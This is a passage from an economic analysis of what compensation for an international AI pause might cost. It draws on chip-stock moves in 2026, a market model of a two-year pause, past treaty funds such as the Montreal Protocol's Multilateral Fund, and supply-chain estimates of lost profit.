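The June figures come from BusinessToday's *Wall Street Slides As AI Spending Fears Hammer Chip Stocks* (2026) and the July figures from The Star's *Nasdaq sinks as AI worries hit chipmakers* (2026). Falls this large occurred twice in the preceding three months, so a single day's prices cannot reliably show what investors thought a pause would cost.

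### How long the fall lasted

Many professionals expected the fall to be brief. The day before trading began, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) reported that market watchers expected limited long-term damage because demand for chips, energy and computing still exceeded supply. *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* (Liu, 2026) cited chip industry sources who said much the same. UBS's Timothy Arcuri did not expect a massive slowdown, but he called the debate a considerable new risk for chip shares because investors' expectations already depended on a very favorable scenario for data-center construction.

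On 15 September, Bank of America's Vivek Arya wrote that he saw no slowing in chip orders or prices. He raised his estimate of the 2030 chip market from $2.7 trillion to $3.2 trillion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Fed begins policy meeting* (2026). The next day the chip index was up 2 percent during trading and ASML about 1 percent, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数涨2%，英伟达股价上涨2.11%* (2026).

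On 17 September, the day after the Federal Reserve raised rates, the index gained another 3.14 percent. 金融界's *美股收涨，半导体板块暴力反弹，英特尔市值一夜飙升超2700亿元，黄仁勋预计明年芯片销量翻倍* (2026) attributes the gain to the Fed's unanimous vote, cheaper oil, lower bond yields and Intel's statement that it could meet only half of its customers' demand. The S&P 500 rose 1.14 percent that day, which at a beta of 2 accounts for 2.3 percentage points of the index's gain. Relief about interest rates therefore probably contributed more to the rebound than any change in investors' views about a pause.

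By 6 October the Nasdaq Composite was at a record, 4.8 percent above its level before Amodei's essay, and Nvidia was worth almost $6 trillion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). Further safety news had come on 29 September, when the press reported that OpenAI had shelved its latest frontier model over safety concerns and that Anthropic's draft prospectus warned of existential risk. Holding back a finished model is closer to a real slowdown than publishing an essay, yet the Nasdaq fell only 0.09 percent that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower amid AI safety concerns, poor economic data* (2026).

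Chip shares later fell much further for other reasons. The Philadelphia index lost 15.7 percent over eight trading days to mid-October, and Reuters' *Nasdaq climbs as chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026) cites worries about interest rates and the financing of AI infrastructure. Korean shares fell 7.57 percent on 15 October (Lee, 2026, *Black Thursday*), more than twice their loss on 14 September. They fell another 5.2 percent on 20 November amid doubts about the returns on AI investment (Lee, 2026, *Seoul stocks dip to 10-month low*). ASML dropped 9.3 percent the same day, after Anthropic's newly listed shares slumped (信報財經新聞, *歐股收市挫2% 科技與礦業股受壓*). A claims body that measured losses over weeks instead of a single day would therefore include large losses unrelated to a pause.

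### What the fall would imply about a pause

Suppose, despite all this, that fear of a pause caused the whole abnormal fall on 14 September. The implied cost would depend on how much more likely investors thought a pause had become. With a beta of 2, Nvidia's abnormal return was −2.4 percent. The dollar figures below use a market value of $6 trillion, roughly its value three weeks later.

| Rise in the probability of a pause | Full loss for the chip index | Full loss for Nvidia | Nvidia's loss in dollars |
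|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 98 percent | 48 percent | $2.9 trillion |
| 10 points | 49 percent | 24 percent | $1.4 trillion |
| 20 points | 25 percent | 12 percent | $0.7 trillion |
| 50 points | 10 percent | 5 percent | $0.3 trillion |

Shares cannot lose more than their entire value, so a rise of less than 4.9 points in the probability of a pause could not by itself explain the fall in the index. A rise of 10 or 20 points seems large for a weekend of essays and interviews. Investors were probably also considering milder outcomes. If the probability of a voluntary slowdown that would cost chipmakers 30 percent of their value rose by 10 points, and the probability of a treaty that would cost them 60 percent rose by 3 points, chip shares should have fallen by 3 + 1.8 = 4.8 percent. This is close to the actual fall of 4.9 percent, but many other combinations would fit as well, and we cannot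 tell from the day's prices which is right.

Prediction markets could in principle measure the change in probability. McCluskey links to several questions about a pause on Manifold, a site where people bet mainly with play money. He considers a pause more likely than most people do and has been bidding the prices up. Since a few traders can move these prices, a treaty fund could hardly use them to pay out billions of dollars.

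The implied losses are also much larger than the claims that Nvidia's accounts would support. Assuming the probability of a pause rose by 10 points, Nvidia's share price implies that shareholders expected a pause to cost them $1.4 trillion. That is about six times the $237 billion of profit the company would lose in a one-year hardware halt, based on its last four quarters. Shareholders count lost growth in every later year, while a fund would probably pay only for losses during the pause.

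### McCluskey's model of a two-year pause

McCluskey built his model partly because he was worried about his own investments, which include Micron and ASML, and partly to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause. In his scenario, job losses and alarming accidents persuade governments in late 2027 that AI is somewhat more dangerous than nuclear weapons. An international agency then restricts the most powerful data centers for two years from the start of 2028.

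Of the three designs, this is closest to a research halt. Spending on training initially falls by 90 percent, and AI progress slows to a fifth of its normal speed. Other high-performance computing slows by 15 percent because regulators cannot perfectly separate harmless research from the research they want to stop. Cheaper computing leads to some extra inference, and robotics advances much as before. After the pause, moderate regulation holds AI progress to half the unrestricted rate.

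The model projects AI revenue to 2040 with and without the pause. It assumes that investors are mostly rational and that price/earnings ratios (share price divided by profit per share) change mainly with expected growth and interest rates. It also includes a brief overreaction, in which nervous investors sell and lenders force others to sell shares bought with borrowed money. Lower interest rates partly offset the fall in share prices. McCluskey expects rates to reach only about 7 percent in 2029 with a pause, compared with 11 percent without one.

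| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | −56.2 percent | −49.5 percent |
| Hyperscalers, including Oracle | $22 trillion | −34.1 percent | −23.8 percent |
| Frontier developers | $3 trillion | −68.9 percent | −63.9 percent |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6 percent | −34.1 percent |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | −12.0 percent | −0.6 percent |
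| Total | $72 trillion | −27.8 percent | −17.6 percent |

In the model, the first day's loss is $20.0 trillion. Over a third of that, $7.3 trillion, returns within a year, and more than half of the recovery is at companies outside AI.

McCluskey describes some of his assumptions as fairly arbitrary and shows what happens when he changes them:

| Assumption | Range tested | S&P 500 | Hyperscalers |
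|---|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | 0.4 to 0.95 | −22.5 to −31.8 percent | −26.8 to −40.4 percent |
| Share of AI's near-term value that needs new training | 0.25 to 0.8 | −22.2 to −31.2 percent | −26.3 to −38.9 percent |
| AI progress after the pause, relative to no regulation | 75 to 30 percent | −24.5 to −30.3 percent | −29.5 to −37.7 percent |
| Yearly growth in available computing | 40 to 80 percent | −24.1 to −30.8 percent | −29.0 to −38.4 percent |
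| Length of the pause | 1 to 4 years | −27.5 to −29.6 percent | −33.7 to −36.7 percent |
| Amount of easy work left for AI to take over | Low to high | −27.1 to −28.4 percent | −33.2 to −34.9 percent |

Changing the first two assumptions together widens the range for the S&P 500 to between −18.9 and −35.9 percent. The second assumption is the hardest to check, because nobody has yet seen how demand for AI changes without new models.

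In the model, a four-year pause lowers the S&P 500 by only 2.1 points more than a one-year pause. Lost sales, by contrast, would rise with every additional quarter of a pause. The model mostly measures a change in what investors believe about AI's long-term future, so it is a poor guide to how much extra compensation a longer pause would require.

The tables also leave out an important risk, because McCluskey assumes that share prices just before the pause would not be a bubble. If AI shares had already lost half their value by 2028, shareholders would have much less left to lose.

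### The $112 trillion of forgone revenue

McCluskey puts the present value of the AI revenue lost to the pause at $112 trillion. Very little of that would disappear during the pause itself. In the model, AI companies earn $0.6 trillion less in 2028 and $1.2 trillion less in 2029 than they would have without it. The gap then widens every year:

| Year | Revenue without a pause | Revenue with a pause | Difference |
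|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $1.5 trillion | $0.9 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| 2030 | $3.8 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| 2035 | $32 trillion | $7 trillion | $25 trillion |
| 2040 | $201 trillion | $26 trillion | $175 trillion |

The yearly differences add up to $543 trillion without discounting, and to $112 trillion when discounted to 2028 at about 18 percent a year. The two years of the pause account for about 1.5 percent of the discounted total, and the years 2038 to 2040 account for more than half.

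Revenue of $201 trillion in 2040 would be over one and a half times the size of today's world economy. Reaching it depends on AI revenue growing by at least 40 percent every year and on annual economic growth rising to 30 percent. McCluskey says the growth figure reflects what markets might predict in 2028 more than his own forecast. Because growth compounds, the 2040 total depends heavily on the yearly rates. If AI revenue grew by 40 percent a year from 2028, instead of starting at 63 percent and slowing gradually, it would reach $86 trillion in 2040, less than half of his figure.

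Regulation after the pause causes part of the gap. If growth returned to its no-pause rates from 2031, revenue in 2040 would be $87 trillion instead of $26 trillion, and the gap with the no-pause case that year would shrink by about a third. Governments might decide on those later rules separately, and there would be no reason for a fund set up to pay for a two-year pause to cover the losses from them.

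The model's summary also gives an "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $840 trillion. That is almost twelve times the combined value of every company in the model before the pause, so it cannot be a loss of existing market value. Of the three totals, only the $20 trillion figure can be compared with share prices.

### Why the model and the market disagree

The model's results are quite different from the market's when scaled down to the size of September's shock. Chip shares fell 5.86 percent, about a tenth of the model's 56.2 percent, which would correspond to a 10-point rise in the probability of McCluskey's pause. In the model, the same rise would lower hyperscaler shares by 3.6 percent and the S&P 500 by 2.9 percent. The S&P 500 lost 0.48 percent, and three of the four largest hyperscalers rose in morning trading.

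The different treatment of capex probably explains part of this. When a company buys a server, the cost reduces its cash at once but its reported profit only gradually, through depreciation. A company that stops building has more cash immediately but only slightly more profit. McCluskey's method relies on price/earnings ratios, so it can easily miss the benefit that Luria described. Investors who look at cash flow would notice it sooner.

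The two events also differ in that investors in September were considering a voluntary slowdown that some developers might ignore, whereas McCluskey models a compulsory pause followed by years of slower progress. Meta could gain from a voluntary slowdown, as Ives argued, but hardly from a compulsory pause. A compulsory pause might also frighten investors into selling almost everything, as McCluskey assumes, though the September essay did not.

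Investors may expect less from AI than McCluskey does. He thinks they will be surprised, mainly in 2027, by how powerful it becomes. Hyperscaler share prices would then include large expected profits from AI by the time his pause began, and the pause would remove much of those profits. If today's prices include little of that profit, a pause now would reduce them by less.

Some of the morning gains could also have come from investors moving money from chip shares into other technology shares, or from news about the individual companies. Moves of 1 or 2 percent are too small to prove that a pause would benefit hyperscalers. But the loss of a third in the model looks too pessimistic for a pause that lets them keep serving customers, unless investors come to expect far more from AI than they do today.

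### Why a lower share price is not a claim

Even an accurate estimate of lost market value would be a poor basis for compensation. A share price includes profits expected decades from now, which no company could prove with reasonable certainty. It also falls when investors become more nervous, even if the company still makes all the sales it had planned. A fund that paid for the 14 September drop would have covered a loss that the Nasdaq as a whole more than recovered within three weeks.

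Courts have seldom awarded compensation for a fall in value alone. In 1915 the US Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking in a residential district. A brickyard owner said the ban had cut his land's value from about $800,000 to $60,000, but he received nothing. Shareholders face a further obstacle, because the law usually treats the loss as the company's. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice rejected Belgium's claim on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company that Spain had allegedly wronged. Many investment treaties now let shareholders claim, but a fund that paid both them and the company would pay for the same loss twice.

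A claims body could still use share prices to test a company's own estimate. Suppose Nvidia claimed $490 billion, the profit its own forecast implies it would lose in a one-year hardware halt, but its abnormal loss of market value on news of the treaty was only $200 billion. Nvidia would have to explain why its shareholders expected a smaller loss. They may have expected a loss of $490 billion but assumed that a fund would repay $290 billion of it. The comparison would therefore be most useful if the treaty ruled out compensation when it was announced, or if investors had good reason to expect none.

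## Past treaty funds beside a year of hyperscaler spending

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, the best-known case of a treaty fund paying companies to stop making something, has paid out $3.9 billion since 1991. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend about $730 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. After adjusting for inflation, that is about 4,000 times the fund's average yearly payments. The ratio is a poor guide to what a pause would cost, because capital expenditure is not a loss and the fund served a much smaller industry. The factories that the fund closed received quite large payments relative to their sales.

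### The ozone fund's cost rule

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It began with CFCs, which companies used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. Many manufacturers switched to HCFCs, which do less damage, and later to HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The protocol now covers all three.

In 1990 the parties created the fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries that comply. An incremental cost is the extra amount a country or company spends because of the treaty. If a refrigerator factory has to buy $3 million of new equipment and then saves $1 million on chemicals, its incremental cost is $2 million. A committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones must approve each payment.

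The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* lists the costs that qualify, including those of converting a factory, buying patents, retraining workers and importing substitutes. It also lists the cost of "premature retirement or enforced idleness" of factories that made the banned chemicals, which is close to what a hardware halt would do to memory lines and chip factories. The committee has to check for double counting, account for savings and consider whether the owner could use the factory for something else. The fund covers recurring costs only for a transition period.

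These rules resemble the basic formula for a claim. They would work well for a memory maker that switched its HBM lines to ordinary memory, because the fund would pay only for the losses the switch did not recover.

### Payments to close factories in China and India

*Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (Seidel, Ye and Andersen, 2015) reports that the treaty's fund approved $275 million to end CFC production in five developing countries. China received $150 million of this in a 1999 agreement and India $82 million a year later. The fund's committee considered how much of its capacity each factory had used, whether it could make other chemicals, how much of it was foreign-owned and how much it exported to developed countries.

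The committee based India's payment partly on the profits that CFC producers would lose, and allowed for the financial effect of converting their factories to other products, including HCFCs. According to Down To Earth's *CFC phase out*, India was to receive the money over ten years as the producers met annual limits on output. Under the agreement, India could not claim again if a factory switched to HCFCs and later had to close.

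Both countries could decide how to use the money. China put $17 million into a factory making an HFC substitute. The country ended production of CFCs and of halons, which are fire-fighting chemicals, nearly three years early, according to the World Bank (2013).

The fund later agreed to pay China to end HCFC production by 2030. UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) gives a maximum of $380 million, while Seidel and colleagues give $385 million over 17 years. China promised to retire unused capacity as well as working factories. Without that condition, owners could have restarted idle factories after collecting the money.

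In December 2024, the Multilateral Fund's committee explicitly accepted as eligible costs the profit lost from closing HFC factories or reducing their output, along with compensation for displaced workers (Multilateral Fund, 2025). India had asked for this in 2015. The fund pays nothing for capacity added after a cut-off date, which is 1 January 2020 for most countries and 1 January 2024 for a second group. A pause treaty could apply a similar date to data centers.

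The new rule is a useful precedent for chipmakers because it allows compensation for lost profit without any finding that a government broke the law. But it remains largely untested. The fund's expert advisers expect China and India to need money only for preparing their HFC production plans in 2027–2029, so the committee has not yet decided how much a large HFC producer's lost profit is worth.

### Contributions to the ozone fund

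The Multilateral Fund has approved $4.49 billion of projects since 1991, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The CFC and HCFC closure agreements described above total at most $660 million, or about 15 percent of that. Most of the rest went to training repair workers, funding government ozone offices and helping companies that used the chemicals.

Governments set the Multilateral Fund's budget every three years. Adding up those budgets overstates the fund's size, because money left over from one period is counted again in the next. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) lists budgets that total $6.3 billion for 1991–2026, of which $5.2 billion was new contributions and $1.1 billion was carried-over money and interest.

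In November 2026 governments agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, the Ozone Secretariat reports. Of this, $360 million is new contributions and $335 million is left over from earlier years. The new contributions are the smallest for any three-year period since 1991–1993, even before adjusting for inflation. The budget covers 41 to 57 percent of what the panel's latest estimate says developing countries would need, which is $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

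Donors had some reason to hold back. The fund had a budget of $965 million for 2024–2026, or $322 million a year, but approved only $138 million of projects in 2025, according to the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025). Even so, donors agreed to only about half of what the experts recommended for a fund with a record of nearly four decades of successful policy, which a new fund for an AI pause would lack.

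### The Gulf War claims

The UN Compensation Commission worked on a much larger scale. The Security Council held Iraq liable for all direct losses from its August 1990 invasion of Kuwait. Claimants sought $352 billion. The commission awarded $52.4 billion, or 15 percent, to about 1.5 million claimants (Gaffey 2022, *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council*).

Governments submitted nearly all of the 2.7 million claims on behalf of their citizens and companies. The commission set fixed sums for people who had fled and paid individuals first. Panels of experts examined the large claims one by one, supported by a staff that grew to more than 300. The panels finished in 2005, but the commission made its last payment in January 2022, nearly 31 years after the Security Council set it up.

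Iraq paid all of the compensation out of its oil exports, and initially had to contribute 30 percent of the proceeds. The Security Council cut this to 25 percent in 2000 and 5 percent in 2003. Iraq paid nothing from late 2014 through 2017 while it fought the Islamic State, then resumed at 0.5 percent and gradually raised its contribution to 3 percent.

Companies, public bodies and governments received $41 billion of the total. The Kuwait Petroleum Corporation won $14.7 billion for lost oil production and sales, according to AP's *UN Panel Pays $600M to Kuwait Oil Firm for Invasion by Iraq*. That is 28 percent of all the money awarded, and it shows that an international body can award a single company a very large sum for lost output. The commission paid no interest, and US prices doubled between 1991 and January 2022, so the last installment was worth about half as much as the same sum in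 1991.

A pause fund could not raise money as the commission did, because no signatory would have committed a wrong. The commission's handling of claims is more relevant. The original claims came to roughly $860 billion in 2026 dollars, more than the four hyperscalers' capex for a year, and the panels still examined them. Chipmakers and governments would probably also claim much more than they could prove, though there is no reason to expect exactly the same 85 percent reduction.

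### Climate funds and Soviet weapons

The Green Climate Fund helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate. Like the ozone fund, it can cover agreed incremental costs, but it also makes loans, buys shares and gives guarantees. By late 2025 it had approved about $19 billion for projects. Donors pledged around $10 billion for 2024–2027, not counting $3 billion that the United States promised and then withdrew.

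A newer climate fund helps poor countries with loss and damage, meaning climate harm they could not avoid. Governments agreed to create it in 2022 and have pledged about $0.8 billion. It planned to commit $250 million in 2025 and 2026. Rich countries insisted on a statement that the money involves no liability or compensation. Governments paying for a pause might want the same wording, so that the payments would not help companies sue over later regulations.

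The United States also paid to secure weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. Under the Nunn-Lugar program, the Defense Department spent roughly $400 million a year between 1992 and 2012, or about $8 billion in total, to dismantle missiles, guard warheads and destroy chemical weapons. American contractors did much of the work, and Russia received equipment and services more often than cash.

In a separate deal, Russia sold the United States uranium from about 20,000 warheads over 20 years for around $17 billion. Power companies used the uranium as reactor fuel, so their customers covered most of the cost. A government that bought accelerators during a pause could similarly recover some of its money by renting them out for inference.

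### The ratios in constant dollars

The table below compares $730 billion of capex with each fund's yearly payments. It adjusts for US consumer prices, assuming 3 percent inflation in 2026 and equal payments each year.

| Fund | Basis for the yearly figure | Per year in 2026 dollars | 2026 capex as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund since 1991 | $3.9 billion paid over 35 years | $0.18 billion | 4,000 |
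| Multilateral Fund, 2027–2029 | Budget of $695 million over three years | $0.23 billion | 3,200 |
| UN Compensation Commission | $52.4 billion paid over 31 years | $2.9 billion | 250 |
| Green Climate Fund | Pledges of $10 billion over four years | $2.5 billion | 290 |
| Loss and damage fund | $250 million planned over two years | $0.13 billion | 5,800 |
| Nunn-Lugar program | $400 million a year, 1992–2012 | $0.74 billion | 1,000 |

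The $3.9 billion in the top row, spread over 35 years, averages $111 million a year. A dollar paid between 1991 and 2025 was worth an average of $1.65 in 2026 prices, so the yearly payment comes to $184 million in those prices. The $730 billion that hyperscalers spend in a year is about 4,000 times as much (3,970 before rounding).

The figures for the two climate funds are pledges and plans, so the true ratios are higher if the funds pay out less. The Compensation Commission's payments were uneven over time, but using their approximate dates instead of spreading them equally would change its ratio by only about 5 percent.

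The Multilateral Fund's payments over its whole history, adjusted for inflation, equal a little over three days of spending by the four hyperscalers at their 2026 rate. The Compensation Commission's payments over 31 years equal about six weeks of that spending.

### Spending is not loss

Capex greatly overstates the loss, so the ratio is more informative if it uses an estimate of lost profit instead. Based on its last four quarters, Nvidia would lose about $237 billion in a one-year hardware halt, or about 1,300 times the Multilateral Fund's yearly payments. In the example where ASML's new tool sales fall by two thirds, it would lose around $14 billion a year, or about 75 times the Fund's yearly payments.

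Even the smaller figure far exceeds any sum the ozone fund has handled. A fund the size of the ozone fund could not compensate ASML, let alone Nvidia.

### Who received the money

The Multilateral Fund paid only developing countries. In 1986, shortly before the protocol, developed countries made roughly 95 percent of the world's CFCs. Their chemical companies received nothing from the fund, so its payments greatly understate what the whole industry lost.

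CFC producers also had a substitute to sell. ICI and DuPont opened the first large factories for the main one in 1990, and by 2015 it sold for $7 a kilogram, slightly more than twice the old CFC price adjusted for inflation. Nvidia would have no comparable replacement for the accelerators it could not sell during a pause, especially if the treaty also restricted better chips.

If an AI fund followed the ozone fund's rule, it would compensate Chinese companies but not American or Dutch ones, because the Montreal Protocol treats China as a developing country. The United States and the Netherlands might accept this if they wanted the pause enough, as rich countries did with CFCs. If they insisted on compensation too, the fund would need a different rule about who pays.

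The ozone fund caps any country's share of total contributions at 22 percent. If a pause fund cost $28 billion a year and kept that cap, the United States would contribute at most $6.2 billion, while its companies would probably have the largest claims. Other countries would be unlikely to accept paying most of the compensation for some of the most profitable companies in the world. American taxpayers would more plausibly compensate American companies directly, leaving the international fund for smaller economies.

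### A much smaller industry

In the mid-1980s the world made a little over 1 million tonnes of CFCs a year. Seidel and colleagues put the price at about $1.50 a kilogram, so yearly sales were about $1.6 billion, or $4.8 billion in 2026 dollars. The Multilateral Fund's $184 million a year is nearly 4 percent of those sales. The same share of the hyperscalers' capex, which is mostly revenue for their suppliers, would be $28 billion a year.

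That comparison makes the fund look more generous than it was, because most of its money went to companies that used CFCs, such as refrigerator makers. An industry group estimated in the 1980s that goods and services depending on CFCs were worth about $28 billion a year in the United States alone. Adjusted for inflation, the fund's payments are 0.2 percent of that amount.

World output has also grown. Between 1991 and 2025 it averaged about $61 trillion a year, and the fund paid out $1.83 for every $1 million of it. The same share of 2026 output, about $125 trillion, would be $229 million.

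| Basis of comparison | Equivalent yearly payment today | 2026 capex as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Constant dollars | $0.18 billion | 4,000 |
| Share of world output | $0.23 billion | 3,200 |
| Share of US sales that depended on CFCs | $1.6 billion | 460 |
| Share of world CFC sales | $28 billion | 26 |

Growth in the world economy therefore explains little of the gap. Most of it comes from the difference in size between the two industries, which depends on whether the CFC industry includes the companies that used the chemicals. The third row is the better comparison for hyperscalers, because they buy the restricted product. Chipmakers sell it, so the closure payments in China and India are more useful for them than either of the last two rows.

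India's four CFC producers made 16 percent of the world total in 1998, according to Trellis. In 1999 they made about 22,600 tonnes. At $1.50 a kilogram, the world price a decade earlier, that output was worth $34 million a year, so the $82 million grant for closing the plants equaled about 2.4 years of sales. China made roughly 45,000 tonnes a year, worth $67 million at the same price, and its $150 million grant equaled 2.2 years of sales. These figures are rough because local prices in the late 1990s may have differed from the earlier world price.

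Two years of sales probably amounted to many years of profit. If the Indian producers made 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, their grant was worth 12 years of profit. They could also keep selling a shrinking quantity of CFCs for most of the decade and use some of their equipment to make HCFCs.

On the same terms, permanently closing Nvidia's data center business would cost between $735 billion and $800 billion. A pause would only suspend the business, so a fund could reasonably pay much less. The ozone fund's payments to producers are a helpful precedent for companies that want compensation, but donors could afford those payments because CFCs were a cheap commodity.

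### What governments have paid outside treaties

Governments have spent far more on their own industries than any of these treaty funds has paid. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in grants for semiconductor manufacturing, in addition to tax credits. TSMC won $6.6 billion for its factories in Arizona, slightly more than the Multilateral Fund has paid to all countries since 1991, adjusted for inflation. Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also won grants, so several likely claimants have already negotiated payments from a government.

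Government grants would affect companies' compensation claims. If a company spent $20 billion on a factory and the government covered $3 billion of that, the company has only $17 billion of its own money at risk.

Bank rescues have been larger still. During the financial crisis that began in 2008, the US Treasury paid out about $443 billion under the Troubled Asset Relief Program to banks, carmakers, the insurer AIG and some homeowners. That is around $680 billion in 2026 dollars, nearly as much as the four hyperscalers' capex this year. Most of the money went to share purchases and loans, and the final cost was only about $31 billion. Loans to data-center owners during a pause could also cost little if the owners repaid them, but they would do little for Nvidia, which has plenty of cash.

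Pandemic aid to small businesses is a closer parallel. In 2020 and 2021 the US government lent them about $800 billion and forgave most of the loans, although no court had ordered it to pay. Many of these businesses had to close or limit their services for public safety. The program shows that a government can quickly finance a temporary shutdown on the scale of a year of hyperscaler capital spending. But its main purpose was to preserve jobs at businesses that might otherwise have failed, and voters would probably be less willing to compensate a chipmaker with an operating margin of 67 percent.

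## Adding the claims together without double counting

If a data-center owner cancels an order for a $35,000 accelerator, its spending and Nvidia's sales both fall by $35,000. Nvidia's parts suppliers lose $6,400 of orders. Adding these figures gives $76,400, more than twice the price of the chip.

### One accelerator from price to parts

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the production cost of a recent Nvidia accelerator that reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000. Nvidia pays about $2,900 for high-bandwidth memory, $1,100 for packaging the memory and processors together, and $900 for the processors. The circuit board, power delivery and final assembly add about $500, and failures add about $1,000. When packaging fails, Nvidia loses the memory and processors in the package.

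If those failures waste memory and processors in proportion to their cost, memory makers receive about $3,700 for each working accelerator and TSMC about $2,200:

| Company | Sales or spending | Paid to the suppliers below | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center owner | $35,000 (spending) | – | – |
| Nvidia | $35,000 | $6,400 | $28,600 |
| Memory maker | $3,700 | – | $3,700 |
| TSMC | $2,200 | – | $2,200 |
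| Other suppliers | $500 | – | $500 |
| Total | $76,400 | | $35,000 |

Value added is a company's sales minus what it pays other companies for parts and materials. The table's figures for the last three companies also include their suppliers' value added.

Most of the error comes from counting both the owner's spending and Nvidia's sales. Counting the parts twice adds only 18 percent because Nvidia keeps so much of the price.

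The cost estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that between 65 and 95 percent of packages work, which puts the cost of failures between $420 and $1,700. The estimate also leaves out Nvidia's research and the racks and networking equipment that Nvidia sells with its chips. Those products probably have lower margins, which would explain why production costs take 25 cents of each dollar of sales in Nvidia's accounts but 18 cents in this estimate. The totals below use the 25 cents from Nvidia's accounts.

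Chip factories use lithography tools and other chipmaking machines for many years, so the price of any one year's chips includes only a small part of the machines' price. A canceled machine order is therefore mostly an additional loss.

Adding companies' lost profits is less likely to double count losses than adding their lost sales. Nvidia's lost profit already excludes the money it no longer pays for memory, so adding its memory supplier's lost profit does not count that money twice.

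Purchase commitments can still cause double counting. Suppose Nvidia has ordered $10 billion of memory that it no longer needs. If Nvidia can cancel for free, the memory maker saves at most 16 cents per dollar of the order and loses at least $8.4 billion. If Nvidia has to pay for memory it cannot use or resell, Nvidia loses $10 billion and the memory maker loses nothing. A fund that accepted both claims would pay at least $18.4 billion for a loss of at most $10 billion.

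### The research halt worked through

A research halt would stop about 19 percent of AI computing. Nvidia's data center sales are running at about $430 billion a year, so it would lose $430 billion × 0.19 = $82 billion in sales. The lost profit would be $55 billion at its operating margin, $61 billion at its gross margin, or $58 billion at the midpoint of the two margins, 71 percent.

Applying the same share to the other sellers gives:

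| Seller | Yearly AI sales | Lost profit per dollar of sales | Lost profit in a one-year research halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $430 billion | 71 cents | $58.0 billion |
| Other chip designers | $60 billion | 50 cents | $5.7 billion |
| HBM makers | $50 billion | 84 cents | $8.0 billion |
| TSMC | $30 billion | 70 cents | $4.0 billion |
| Toolmakers | $50 billion | 57 cents | $5.4 billion |
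| Total | | | $81.1 billion |

The figure for other chip designers is a rough estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom earned about $5.5 billion from Google's TPUs in one quarter of early 2026, on about 440,000 chips, or roughly $12,000 each. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter. Shipments at that rate and price would be worth around $40 billion a year. AMD, Amazon's suppliers and others might add $20 billion.

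Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* values TPUs at the price Google pays its suppliers. That works while Google is the only direct customer. Once Google resells TPUs to companies such as Anthropic, adding Google's sales to Broadcom's would count the same chips twice.

TSMC's $30 billion is also an estimate. By Epoch AI's count, the four largest American AI chip designers spent $15.3 billion on processor wafers and packaging and $31.5 billion on HBM in 2025. Applying that ratio to $50 billion of HBM gives $24 billion for TSMC. TSMC's own statements about 2025 suggest a somewhat higher figure.

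Two rough estimates are available for toolmakers' losses. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that toolmakers receive 3 to 4 percent of a data center's cost. That would be $29 billion to $38 billion of the $957 billion that nine large technology companies expect to spend in 2026. But ASML alone would lose about $25 billion if its new tool sales fell by two thirds, so the table assumes $50 billion for all toolmakers, half of it ASML's.

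The lost-profit shares for TSMC and the smaller chip designers are assumptions, because these companies do not report profits on AI products separately. TSMC's share could be too high. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and advanced packaging but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor output. TSMC could therefore find other customers for its processor lines much more easily than for its packaging equipment.

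So far the calculation does not include inference. If inference customers bought half of the chips that researchers no longer wanted, the sellers' lost profit would fall from $81 billion to $41 billion.

Data-center owners would also lose money on research chips they had already installed. Suppose AI data centers worldwide have a book value of $1 trillion, roughly a year's spending by the nine companies. A research halt would affect 19 percent of that, or $190 billion. If servers last six years and buildings 20, these assets lose 12.6 percent of their original cost each year, or about $24 billion. If owners recover half of this by using the assets for inference, the stranded value is $12 billion and the total loss is $53 billion.

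Including investors' required return would raise the stranded value from $12 billion to $19 billion, at the rates in Epoch AI's cost model for a one-gigawatt data center. To include that return, the model charges 24 percent of the cost of servers and 13 percent of the cost of buildings each year.

Buyers would spend $47 billion less on accelerators, but they would also lose the income they expected from the chips, which would offset most of the saving. If the chips would have earned back only 90 cents per dollar spent, buyers would gain about $5 billion, and the companies' combined net loss would be $48 billion.

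### Totals for the three designs

The totals for other kinds of pause use these inputs:

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's yearly data center sales without a pause | $334 billion | $430 billion | $690 billion |
| Exposed share, run cap | 2 percent | 3 percent | 4 percent |
| Exposed share, research halt | 15 percent | 19 percent | 27 percent |
| Lost demand replaced by other uses, run cap | 100 percent | 90 percent | 50 percent |
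| Lost chip sales replaced by inference, research halt | 90 percent | 50 percent | None |
| Owners' lost income replaced by inference, research halt | 90 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Book value of AI data centers | $650 billion | $1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| New buildings left empty by a hardware halt | None | Half | All |

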